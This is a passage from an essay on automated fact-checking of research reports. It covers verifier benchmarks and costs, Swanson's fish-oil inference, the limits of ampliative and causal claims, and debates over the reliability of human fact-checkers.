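### Whether the benchmark favours DeepFact-Eval

DeepFact-Eval was used in the last two rounds of revision, so it helped shape the labels it is scored against. When its verdict differed from a label, its evidence could lead to a change in the label. Verdicts from SAFE and VeriScore could not affect the labels this way. DeepFact-Eval's lead over SAFE is about 171 sentences, and the experts worked on 247 and 182 sentences in those two rounds, so the revisions could account for a noticeable part of the lead.

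Huang and colleagues say they didn't let the other checkers contest the labels because none of them outperformed DeepFact-Eval on the hidden sentences. They told the experts that the agents made errors and that their own earlier labels contained errors too, and did not reveal how good each agent was. These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can fit a benchmark to the agents' reasoning style and search habits, and they plan further expert audits to correct this.

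Existing datasets provide a check that doesn't depend on these revisions. DeepFact-Eval matched 84.6% of the labels in a sample from SciFact, which contains scientific claims, and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, which contains claims from language models' answers. It matched only 55% in ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts. Huang and colleagues re-examined cases of disagreement and decided that many of the labels were wrong or unclear. One SciFact label supported the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, although the study behind it had only failed to find a link with common variants of the gene.

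After these corrections, DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy is 94.7% on SciFact and 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. The original labels do seem to contain errors, but this method can only raise the score, because nobody checked any cases where DeepFact-Eval and the label were wrong in the same way.

The samples also left out the claims that matter most here. Huang and colleagues removed SciFact claims that the abstract gave no information about and Factcheck-Bench claims labelled "not supported". For ExpertQA, they kept only answers that experts considered definitely correct or definitely incorrect. The results therefore provide little evidence of how DeepFact-Eval handles a claim that the literature doesn't address.

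DeepFact-Bench includes claims that need inference, but its scope is narrower than that of deep research reports. Its question-writing instructions ruled out requests for predictions, opinions or novel experiments. Huang and colleagues also classed speculative statements as non-verifiable, such as that a technique could revolutionise personalised medicine. The high accuracy on the benchmark applies to reports that synthesise existing research, and there is no reason to assume it would be the same for a forecast or a policy recommendation.

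### Newer verifiers

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to manage the whole checking process. The model groups claims about the same person or event and estimates its confidence in each. If it is confident about the whole group, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise, it searches and writes a short memo that it can use for every claim in the group. It makes about 3 searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE.

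They tested it on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers whose claims human annotators labelled. Their main measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't do well by approving everything. The false approval rate below is the percentage of unsupported claims that a checker labelled supported.

| Checker | Macro-F1 | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 60.9 | 50.3 |
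| SAFE | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| FIRE | 69.3 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without search | 72.2 | 42.1 |
| EAVer | 74.1 | 35.9 |

A strong model that relied on memory alone did better than the older checkers that used a search engine. So for ordinary factual claims, model quality can matter more than web access. But even the best checker here approved more than a third of the unsupported claims.

A weakness of the comparison is that the checkers were graded on somewhat different sets of claims. Each checker extracts its own claims, and Zheng and colleagues graded only those whose wording resembled a claim on the annotators' list. FIRE's claims matched the list much less well than EAVer's.

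Search tools also help more with some verdicts than with others. In *OpenFC* (2026), tools raised GPT-5.4's overall accuracy from 44% to 65%, but the model recognised only 9% of the claims with conflicting evidence, up from 1% without them.

### The cost of reading everything

DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 processes about 517,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each sentence it checks, which is several books' worth of text. At December 2025 prices, this cost $1.16 per sentence, or about $48 for the 41 sentences that the test set contains from an average report. Checking every factual sentence in a report with 300 of them would cost about $350.

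Checking only the cited pages is far cheaper. Han and colleagues spent 95 cents per thousand claims on this step, with an F1 score of 87. DeepFact-Eval costs roughly 1,200 times as much per verdict, partly because of the language models involved, but it also has the harder task of finding its own evidence.

Checking several claims together saves money in both systems but affects accuracy differently. When DeepFact-Eval handled ten sentences at a time, the cost fell to 21 cents per sentence and accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%. When Han and colleagues grouped twenty claims that cited the same page, the cost fell from $12.84 to $3.46 per thousand claims and the F1 score rose from 87 to 92. This is probably because claims that cite the same page need the same evidence, whereas ten sentences from a report may each need different papers.

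Another way to save money is to check fewer claims. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare research reports and select for verification only the claims that could affect its judgment. The program then looks at the cited pages and, if necessary, runs a limited search. This focuses the checking on a report's main conclusions, but an error will go unnoticed if the model doesn't identify the claim as important.

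### Where the literature runs out

Lower prices and better models will probably make it routine to read the literature this thoroughly, but some claims would still be open. Huang and colleagues describe their verifiers as literature reviewers rather than laboratory scientists, because the verifiers can only compare a claim with existing publications and cannot run experiments or simulations. For the claim about construction scheduling, a better verifier would more reliably report that the evidence is inconclusive. To find out whether reinforcement learning is the best approach, someone would have to test it and its rivals on the same scheduling problems.

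## Conclusions that no source states

Published papers sometimes contain everything needed to suggest a conclusion that nobody has drawn. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". His main example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. One group of papers linked dietary fish oil to certain changes in the blood, and another contained evidence that similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. Neither group mentioned the other. Swanson, who was dean of the University of Chicago's Graduate Library School (Smalheiser, 2017, *Rediscovering Don Swanson*), put them together and suggested that fish oil might help these patients. He reached this conclusion by reading, without treating anyone.

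Other researchers soon tested fish oil in a clinical trial, so we can compare what a claim checker could have established in 1986 with what happened in patients.

### Swanson's argument as a tree

*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a software tool for finding such connections, describes Swanson's search. He started with papers on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had more viscous (thicker) blood and stiffer red blood cells, which have trouble passing through narrow vessels. He then searched the literature on these blood properties for titles that did not mention Raynaud's. Some of those papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.

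The argument has a conclusion at the top and three branches below it:

```
Fish oil helps patients with Raynaud's syndrome
├── Fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more deformable
├── Some patients with Raynaud's have more viscous blood and stiffer red cells
└── In these patients, fish oil changes the blood enough to reduce attacks
```

A search in 1986 could have settled the branches about fish oil and patients' blood, although only a few reports supported the one about blood. No paper stated the last branch or the conclusion.

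The last branch is the warrant, the assumption that justifies the step from the evidence to the conclusion. It could be wrong even if both findings about blood were right. Fish oil's effect might be too small to matter in a cold hand, or it might not occur in people who already have the disease. Thick blood might also accompany the attacks without causing them.

A checker might not find the relevant papers, and so never reach the warrant. VeriScore uses the claim as its search query, and a query about fish oil and Raynaud's favours pages that mention both, but in 1986 the relevant papers each mentioned only one. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in retrieval by similarity of meaning. A claim that a treatment reduces a symptom tends to bring up papers that discuss both, whether or not they show that the treatment works.

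To find Swanson's evidence, a checker would have to search for blood viscosity, which the claim doesn't mention. Researchers in Swanson's field call this closed discovery, because the two end terms are known and only the term connecting them is missing. DeepFact-Eval, which aims its queries at different parts of the literature, could plausibly find the connecting term. It would then have confirmed two findings, but it would not have tested the warrant, which is the assumption that lets those findings support the claim.

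### What the trial found

In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), DiGiacomo and colleagues reported a double-blind trial with 32 patients. They randomly assigned each patient to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, the placebo. After 12 weeks, everyone took olive oil for five more weeks. The researchers used water baths as cold as 10 °C and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop.

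After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. The benefit was greatest in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease. The researchers could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of 11 such patients on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. They concluded that fish oil helps in primary but not secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another illness such as scleroderma.

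This is encouraging but weak evidence. DiGiacomo and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.05 for the difference between 5 of 11 and 1 of 9. A two-sided Fisher's exact test, a common choice for groups this small, gives about 0.16 for the same counts, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The negative result is also weak, because at least 20 of the 32 patients had primary Raynaud's, which leaves at most 12 with the secondary form, split between the two oils.

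Later research did not settle the matter. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009), a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, included three trials of essential fatty acids, which include the active ingredients of fish oil. It found no significant differences for the nutritional supplements, but most of the 20 trials were poor in quality and predated 1990.

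The trial also tested Swanson's conclusion but not his whole argument. DiGiacomo and colleagues expected a benefit partly because the fatty acids in fish oil improve how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. If fish oil works this way, Swanson's conclusion could be right even if his reasoning about viscosity is wrong.

Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited an early conference summary of the trial as support for his method, claiming only that unconnected literatures are potential sources of new knowledge. The summary referred to patients with Raynaud's in general, but the full paper limited the benefit to the primary form. A checker that found only Swanson's letter could have labelled the broader claim as supported.

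### Reasoning that goes beyond its premises

Swanson's step from changes in the blood to relief for patients is an ampliative inference, because its premises, if true, make the conclusion more likely but do not guarantee it. Predictions and generalisations from a sample are also ampliative.

Confirming the premises of an ampliative inference can leave most of the uncertainty in place. Let E be the statement that both findings about blood are correct, and C the conclusion that fish oil helps. Then

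$$P(C) = P(C \mid E)\,P(E) + P(C \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks E is 80% likely, and that C is 30% likely if E is true and 5% likely otherwise. The reader should then give C a probability of 25%. If a checker confirms both findings beyond doubt, the probability of C rises only to 30%. The remaining doubt is about whether the effects chain together in patients, which the checker hasn't examined.

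New information can also weaken an ampliative conclusion without casting doubt on any premise. If a patient turns out to have scleroderma, which damages the blood vessels themselves, less viscous blood is less likely to help, but everything in Swanson's sources may still be true. New information can undermine a valid deduction only by showing that a premise is false. So a checker that allows ampliative conclusions has to look for reasons they might fail, as well as evidence that the premises are true.

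Similar premises led to a disappointing result for intermittent claudication, which is leg pain during walking caused by narrowed arteries. According to *Nutritional Interventions for Patients with Intermittent Claudication*, older studies also reported that fish oil had favourable effects on blood viscosity, and the mechanism is biologically plausible. In the OMEGA-PAD I trial, 80 patients took fish oil or a placebo for a month. Fish oil raised blood omega-3 levels, but the arteries' ability to widen did not improve significantly more than with the placebo. A follow-up trial lasting three months found no clear benefit for walking. One study suggests that some subgroups may respond, depending on body mass index and genes, but average results are mixed to null.

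### Refusing the step or allowing it

A strict checker would mark both fish-oil conclusions as unsupported until someone publishes a direct test, while a permissive one would mark both as supported because their premises are documented and their mechanisms make sense. Neither policy distinguishes the conclusion with an encouraging trial from the one with disappointing trials.

Wu and colleagues, whose program compares research reports, chose the strict policy for checking individual claims. Their instructions to the verifier include "Joint evidence may support a claim, but do not infer missing premises." Under this rule, the verifier may combine a paper on fish oil with a paper on patients' blood, but it may not assume that the effect carries over to patients. It must also report when the evidence is inadequate and may not fill the gap from the language model's memory.

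This protection is needed because a language model can nearly always write a plausible sentence connecting two findings, and a permissive checker would accept the conclusion because of it. Such a checker would often pass the "smoothed" claims that Singha Roy and colleagues studied, which go further than the evidence warrants.

The harm done by strict checking depends on how the verdict is used. If a report's score is the share of its claims that are supported, sound new conclusions lower it. Wu and colleagues partly avoid this because their verifier does not assign scores. The program passes the verifier's findings to a separate judge, which is instructed that a lack of support in the available material does not make a claim false. When the program compares two reports, it also evaluates their reasoning, including whether the inferences are valid.

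A writer can also make a claim easier to check by asserting less. "Fish oil helps patients with Raynaud's" goes well beyond the evidence of 1986, but "published findings give a reason to test fish oil in Raynaud's" hardly goes beyond it. Swanson claimed only that fish oil might help. A checker that drops "might" when extracting the claim turns a defensible statement into one that nobody could have verified at the time.

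### Writing the warrant down

The checker can also state the warrant and treat it as a further claim. For Swanson's argument, the warrant might be, "A reduction in viscosity of the size that fish oil produces is enough to reduce attacks in people with Raynaud's." With this added, the conclusion follows much more directly, and a reader can see which assumption it depends on.

Once the warrant is written down, the checker can also search for evidence about it. A trial in Raynaud's patients of another treatment that makes blood less viscous would bear on the warrant, even if it never mentioned fish oil. The checker could also look up how much fish oil reduces viscosity and compare that with the difference in viscosity between patients and healthy people. If the evidence turns out to cover only primary Raynaud's, the checker could narrow the conclusion to match.

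How much it helps to state the warrant, the assumption that links the evidence to the conclusion, depends on the wording. A warrant such as "If fish oil makes blood less viscous and patients have viscous blood, then fish oil helps them" only restates the inference as a conditional. It gives a checker no new evidence to look for, and anyone who doubted the inference will also doubt the conditional.

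Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, used conditionals of this kind to create a puzzle about logic itself. In *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), a short dialogue, Achilles presents an argument about a triangle:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

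The Tortoise accepts A and B but refuses to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant another premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still won't accept Z until Achilles has written down D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles then adds E in the same way. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles' notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

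According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Carroll's dialogue received no response in his lifetime, but philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. The dialogue shows why a claim checker can't avoid inference by splitting an argument into claims it can look up. Each time the checker turns a step into a premise, someone still has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the longer list of premises.

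Writing down warrants can still be useful despite the dialogue. Achilles' argument was already valid, so premise C added nothing that a competent reasoner needed. Swanson's argument had a real gap, and a specific warrant turns that gap into a question about viscosity and patients that evidence can help answer. The list of premises becomes endless only when someone demands that every remaining step become a premise too.

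A common reply to Carroll is that inference is a skill, which a person can have without accepting a further premise. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, a page on a fan-run wiki, quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who wrote that learning to infer "is learning to do something". Winch's more general point was that no set of explicit rules can fully describe how to apply rules properly. The same page also mentions Isashiki Takahiro, who concluded in 1999 that all previous attempts to solve the puzzle had failed and began a new one.

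For a claim checker, the reply means that a judge, human or machine, must be able to recognise when a conclusion follows, and adding premises can't replace that ability. The ability is fairly easy to test on deductions, because the right answers are known, but harder to test on ampliative inferences, where the premises don't guarantee the conclusion and competent judges can disagree about how much they support it.

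Wu and colleagues provide some evidence about how well current systems do. They had an AI model edit 40 research reports to make each one better, worse or equally good. The edits kept the factual material and mainly changed the analysis, the synthesis and how the report qualified its claims. Human reviewers confirmed the direction of each change. Wu and colleagues' program correctly identified the direction in 32 of the 56 judgments about reasoning (57%). Scoring each report separately, with the same language model and criteria covering the same ground, got 27 right (48%).

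Guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the program can detect changes in reasoning, but not reliably. Wu and colleagues used the same data to choose the cut-off for what counts as a change, which probably makes these figures somewhat too high.

A more direct test would use conclusions that someone later checked by experiment. A judge could read only the papers available before each experiment and estimate how likely the conclusion was. Over many cases, its estimates should match how often the experiments confirmed the conclusions. Swanson's example is too famous to use, because the outcome is probably in the training data of any current language model.

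### Claims that something does not exist

Swanson's letter also described his suggestion about fish oil as "a hypothesis not previously proposed". Claims like this are common in research reports, often in the form "no study has shown" or "the first to". No single paper can prove such a claim, because it is about everything that has been published, though one earlier paper would be enough to refute it.

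An ordinary claim gains support when a search finds something. A claim of absence gains support when a search finds nothing, and how much depends on how good the search was. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a relevant paper exists, and r the probability that the search would find it if it did. If the search comes back empty, then

$$P(\text{paper exists} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

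If there is a 50% chance that a relevant paper exists, and the search finds 90% of such papers, an empty result lowers that chance to 9%. If the search finds only 40% of them, the chance is still 38%. A checker can roughly estimate the share a search finds by running the same kind of search for similar papers known to exist. Without such an estimate, an empty result is hard to interpret.

Different terminology can make r very low. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case involving The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. It presented micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent as a new contribution, although updating a model using small groups of training examples is a standard technique. The system screens its ideas against a database of papers, but its simple keyword searches didn't match its wording to the terms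 other researchers use.

VeriScore's rules don't work well for claims that something doesn't exist. If none of ten snippets mentions an earlier study, the rules treat that as no evidence, so the verdict is "inconclusive" unless some page states that no such study exists. If a page does, the verdict depends on how careful and how recent the search behind that statement was. A 1985 review could have correctly stated that nobody had tested fish oil in Raynaud's, and a checker could still find that sentence after the 1989 trial.

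The wording also needs care. *Nutritional Strategies to Increase Nitric Oxide Signaling in Raynaud's Phenomenon*, a review, states that no complementary or alternative therapy has proven its efficacy. That may be a fair summary, but it's easy to turn into "no study has shown a benefit", which is false if the 1989 trial counts as showing one, or into "studies have shown that these therapies don't work", which is a much stronger claim than a lack of proof. The 2009 meta-analysis described the literature as inconclusive overall, although it did conclude that one therapy, biofeedback, does not work.

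Swanson had better grounds for his claim than an empty keyword search. He had examined the two groups of papers and found that they shared no articles and that nobody had cited them together. This is good evidence that the connection was missing from the published literature, but weaker evidence that nobody had thought of it. The summary of the trial that Swanson cited appeared in April 1988, and each patient took part for 17 weeks, so DiGiacomo and colleagues must have planned the trial well before then. They may have had the idea before they could have read Swanson's paper.

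Establishing who was first can depend on laboratory notebooks, grant applications or private conversations, which a web search cannot reach. A checker can sometimes refute a claim of priority by finding an earlier publication. Otherwise, it can usually confirm only that it found no earlier publication in the places it searched, up to a certain date.

### Proof checking and experiment

Some methods can settle a claim that no source states. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and run it through a proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests every step against fixed rules of inference. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, even if nobody has published it. The checker avoids Carroll's endless list of premises because it applies its rules without needing a further premise that permits it to.

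This certainty covers only the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement matches the mathematician's claim in ordinary language and that its assumptions are the intended ones. A proof checker could also confirm that Swanson's conclusion follows from a suitably worded warrant, but not that the warrant is true of patients.

An experiment can provide that kind of evidence. The fish-oil trial produced measurements that didn't exist in 1986, and it tested the effect on patients directly, so nobody had to assume that a change in viscosity would be large enough. However, generalizing from 32 patients to everyone with Raynaud's also goes beyond the evidence, and the results for the secondary form show how much caution that requires. The trial also took months, while a search takes seconds or minutes.

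A checker that can't run a proof or an experiment can give a more useful answer than "unsupported". For Swanson's 1986 claim, it could have reported that published studies supported both findings about blood, that nobody appeared to have tested fish oil in Raynaud's patients, and that a controlled trial would be needed to find out whether it helps.

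## Causal claims

In the fish-oil trial, the researchers decided who took which oil. Most published evidence about causes comes from people who chose a treatment themselves or whose doctor chose it for them. A claim checker can easily find the figures from such studies, but those figures may not settle whether the treatment caused the outcome.

An association is a pattern in what people have observed, while a causal claim is about what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose that pupils with private tutors get lower marks than their classmates, because parents mostly hire tutors for children who are struggling. Tutoring then goes with lower marks, but it may still raise the marks of every child who receives it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the two quantities are

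$$P(\text{good marks} \mid \text{tutor}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{good marks} \mid do(\text{tutor}))$$

The first is the share of tutored pupils who get good marks, which school records would show. The second is the share of pupils who would get good marks if someone gave every pupil a tutor. A researcher estimating the second has to allow for the earlier struggles. Those struggles are a confounder, a factor that influences both who gets the treatment and how well they do.

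### How correct figures can point both ways

A 1986 comparison of two kidney-stone treatments has become a standard example. One was open surgery, and the other was a less invasive procedure in which surgeons removed the stone through a small puncture in the back. The table shows how many treatments succeeded.

| Stones | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
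| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better with both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because large stones are harder to treat, and they made up 75% of the open-surgery cases but only 23% of the puncture cases. The overall figures therefore partly compare hard cases with easy ones.

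A fairer comparison asks how each treatment would have done with the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. Weighting the success rates by these shares gives

$$\text{Open surgery: } 0.51 \times 93.1\% + 0.49 \times 73.0\% \approx 83.3\%$$

$$\text{Puncture: } 0.51 \times 86.7\% + 0.49 \times 68.8\% \approx 77.9\%$$

Open surgery now leads by about as much as it trailed before. But this difference estimates the treatment's effect only if stone size was the sole confounder. The patients may also have differed in age or general health, and the surgeons in experience.

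Dividing the patients into groups does not always give the better answer. The same counts could have come from a randomised trial of two drugs, with rows for normal and high blood pressure after treatment instead of small and large stones. The second drug would then have left 270 of 350 patients with normal blood pressure, and the first only 87. If the second drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same final blood pressure would hide most of its benefit, and the overall figures, 83% against 78%, would be the right ones to use.

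The two cases differ because a treatment can change a patient's later blood pressure but not the size the stone had before treatment. This can't be determined from the counts alone. A checker that looks up "the puncture works better than open surgery" could therefore read every number correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. It might label the claim supported if the search returned the overall rates, and contradicted if it returned the rates by stone size.

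A capable language model may well use the fact that stone size comes before the operation to choose the right comparison. That would take causal reasoning, and more pages repeating the same counts wouldn't help.

### What can settle a causal claim

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments by chance. On average, this balances the groups in stone size, age and factors nobody has measured. If the outcomes then differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the treatment probably caused the difference. The result can still mislead if many patients drop out, and it applies most directly to people like those in the trial.

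When a trial isn't possible, researchers can use an observational design and state the assumptions it needs. To find out whether a housing subsidy lowered rents, they might compare cities that introduced it with cities that did not. If rents rose by 4% in the first group and 7% in the second, the estimated effect is a reduction of three percentage points, even though rents rose in both groups. A checker that searched only for whether rents fell after the subsidy would get the wrong answer.

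The warrant for this estimate is the assumption that, without the subsidy, rents would have risen at the same rate in both groups. A checker can look for evidence about that assumption. If rents in the two groups had moved together for the previous ten years, the assumption would be more plausible. If the subsidised cities had also started building more homes, the new homes might explain the difference.

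### What a page asserting a cause is worth

A web page stating that the subsidy lowered rents is direct evidence that someone claims it did. Its strength as evidence about rents depends on how its author reached that conclusion. If the author relied on a study, the page can't be better evidence of the effect than the study is.

Bayes' rule shows how much the method matters. Let H be the hypothesis that a treatment works, and R a positive result from a study of it. Then

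$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\text{not } H \mid R)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a treatment works. An observational study with serious confounding might find an association 90% of the time if the treatment works and 60% of the time if it doesn't, so a positive result would raise the probability only to 39%. A good randomised trial might give a positive result 80% of the time if the treatment works and 5% of the time if it doesn't, so a positive result would raise the probability to 87%.

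Ten news articles about the observational study would leave the probability at 39%, because they all depend on the same result. But VeriScore can label the claim supported based on just one such article, because its rules don't cover how anyone established the cause.

News articles may also add a causal claim that the study never justified. In *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies*, Seifert, Harrington and colleagues (2022) report that people often infer or accept a causal claim from correlational evidence. They studied college students who read brief media reports of behavioural research. A writer who makes the same mistake can create a page that states the causal claim, which is what a claim checker searches for.

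### The dispute over human fact-checkers

Political scientists and communication researchers were arguing about such claims before language models began checking them. American organisations such as PolitiFact rate politicians' statements on a scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticised fact-checkers' ratings of causal claims. They also objected that fact-checkers treated a statement containing several facts as one fact, rated predictions before the events had happened, and chose statements unsystematically, which could give a false impression of how honest a politician is.

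They traced the bad practices to an assumption that facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for genuine political debate about them. A fact-checker who assumes this will tend to think that politicians who read the evidence differently are lying. For the housing subsidy, the objection would be that two honest economists could disagree about its effect because they assume different things about what rents would have done without it.

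Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had overgeneralised from anecdotes. She compared how FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's fact-checker had rated the same claims in political advertisements from 2008 and 2012. According to Ballotpedia's *Academic studies of political fact-checking*, she sorted the ratings into true and at least partly false. Even the two organisations that agreed least gave matching verdicts 95% of the time. Amazeen inferred that the ratings were accurate because organisations working separately had reached the same conclusions.

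Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political biases, in effect a confounder, could explain the agreement just as well as shared access to the truth. He also objected that Amazeen's data contained so few "true" ratings that the fact-checkers would have agreed almost regardless of their reasoning.

The second objection is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose two fact-checkers each rate 8% of claims true and 92% at least partly false, and choose which ones at random. They would still agree 85% of the time:

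$$0.92^2 + 0.08^2 \approx 0.85$$

A measure called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. With actual agreement of 95%, it comes to roughly

$$\frac{0.95 - 0.853}{1 - 0.853} \approx 0.66$$

Amazeen reported an alpha of 0.66, which she considered high enough. The 8% in this calculation is an assumption chosen to reproduce her figure, but the calculation shows how 95% agreement can be much less impressive than it sounds. It doesn't show that the agreement was meaningless, because 0.66 is still well above chance.

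Uscinski also complained that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about the causes of political, social and economic events. This seems to be his best point. Two fact-checkers could agree that a subsidy lowered rents simply because both had read the same press release. However, some causal claims can be checked because they rest on good trials. Amazeen's argument that fact-checkers are useful against unambiguous deception also still holds, because much of that deception concerns facts anyone can look up.

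Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) describe earlier findings on agreement between fact-checkers as conflicting. *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021) cites one study in which agreement varied by topic and another in which it was good for obvious truths and falsehoods but lower for ambiguous statements.

Nieminen and Sankari also examined a random sample of PolitiFact's work from 2007 to 2019. Of 846 rated statements, 33% combined several claims under one rating, and the researchers considered 11% uncheckable, for instance because the statements were vague or about the future. They did not assess how PolitiFact handled causal claims, because they were studying how it chose and checked statements, not whether its ratings were correct.

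### What changes when the checker is a program

A program can avoid some of these problems. It can split a statement into atomic claims and label each one separately, although splitting may discard the causal link, as with Chuck Norris's "solidified" reputation. It can also check every politician's speeches in full, which would remove much of the bias in selecting statements. Current checkers are still more likely to select claims with names and numbers, but their designers could change this.

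A program can also be more consistent than human fact-checkers. *The epistemic status of reproducibility in political fact-checking* (Fernández-Roldán and Teira, 2024) gives two examples from Newtral, a Spanish fact-checker. The regional president of Andalusia claimed that her region had the same number of graduates as countries like Germany, and that it had created more jobs than any other Spanish region. Newtral rated both claims true, but interpreted the first as a percentage and the second as an absolute number.

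A fixed rule would prevent Newtral from switching between using percentages and dividing patients into groups without explanation. But someone would have to write the rule, and always using one method could be as misleading as always using the other. Fernández-Roldán and Teira conclude that algorithms alone are unlikely to settle which claims to check, which sources to trust or which scale of verdicts to use.

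Uscinski's argument about agreement probably applies even more strongly to claim-checking programs. Unlike two newsrooms, which employ different people, two programs may use the same language model and search engine. They can then make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. *Fact-checking in journalism* (Suomalainen, Nykanen and colleagues, 2025) lists causal relations as one of three basic challenges for fact-checking and warns that AI systems may replicate human biases.

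The objection to rating contestable causal claims also applies when a program does the rating. Fernández-Roldán and Teira point out that repeating a study persuades scientists only if they already agree on what the intervention is and which confounders to control for. They mention trials of praying for patients, some of which found small benefits. Many scientists would remain unconvinced however often the trials were repeated, because there is no accepted mechanism and no standard way to pray. Similarly, if a program returns "supported" a hundred times for the claim about rents, that shows only that the program is consistent.

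### Tests on misrepresented science

A checker may have to recognise that a real paper doesn't justify the conclusion someone has drawn from it. *Missci* (Glockner et al., 2024) is an early test of this ability, built from 208 inaccurate health claims that each misrepresent a scientific publication. It requires comparing the claim with the study behind it, whereas many older tests of fallacy detection used arguments whose flaw was visible in the text.

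*Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024), a follow-up, describes the test's structure. Each argument has one accurate premise, taken from the paper, and at least one fallacious premise that the claim needs but doesn't state. In one example, a claim that something is effective in people rests on a study of cell cultures. The accurate premise would be that it worked in the cells. The unstated premise, a false warrant, would be that what works in cell cultures also works in people.

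The language model under test receives the claim, the accurate premise and a summary of the part of the study that exposes the problem. It must write out the missing premise and assign it to one of nine classes of fallacy. The model therefore has to identify where the reasoning fails, not just label the claim "unsupported".

In other respects, the task is easier than real checking. The model already has the relevant part of the study, so it doesn't need to find it. All 208 claims are inaccurate, so the test can't show how often a model would find fault with a sound causal conclusion, and it wouldn't detect a checker that rejected every inference from a study to a claim.

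In newer work, Huang and colleagues planted errors in deep research reports for DeepFact-Bench, following a list of failures they had seen in real model output. One was causal inversion, which swaps cause and effect. For example, "low marks lead parents to hire tutors" might become "tutors lead to low marks". The list also included merging separate facts into a misleading claim and generalising a result too far.

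DeepFact-Eval's overall accuracy on the benchmark doesn't show how accurate it is on causal sentences. An inverted claim is relatively easy to catch if the original paper states the direction clearly, because the checker only has to compare the claim with the paper. The kidney-stone comparison is harder because the checker must decide which figures answer the question.

The kidney-stone counts could be used to test a checker. It would see the same counts twice, once divided by stone size and once relabelled as the drug trial and divided by blood pressure after treatment. It should rely on the divided figures for the kidney stones and the overall figures for the drug trial. A language model that had only memorised the kidney-stone example would probably choose the divided figures both times.

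### Causal claims that a checker can settle

Causal claims are easiest to settle when a good systematic review covers them. In such a review, researchers look for all the studies on a question, using a method described in advance, and assess their quality. If the review combines several large randomised trials with consistent results, a checker can rely on work that it couldn't do itself. The checker still has to confirm that the review covers the same treatment, comparison, outcome and kind of patient as the claim. A review of weak trials may not settle the claim, as with the nutritional supplements for Raynaud's.

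Some causal claims are settled without randomised trials. No trial has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking, but many kinds of evidence show that smoking causes lung cancer, and health authorities have reviewed that evidence at length. The table shows how a checker's answer might depend on the evidence. The drug and subsidy examples are invented.

| Claim | What the checker finds | What it can report |
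|---|---|---|
| Drug A prevents more strokes than drug B | A systematic review of large, consistent randomised trials | Supported for patients like those in the trials |
| Smoking causes lung cancer | Reviews of extensive observational and laboratory evidence | Supported, without a randomised trial of smoking |
| The subsidy lowered rents | One study comparing cities with and without it | Supported if rents would otherwise have risen equally |
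| Winning in 1968 solidified Chuck Norris's reputation | Writers who credit the victory | Some writers believe this, but the cause remains open |

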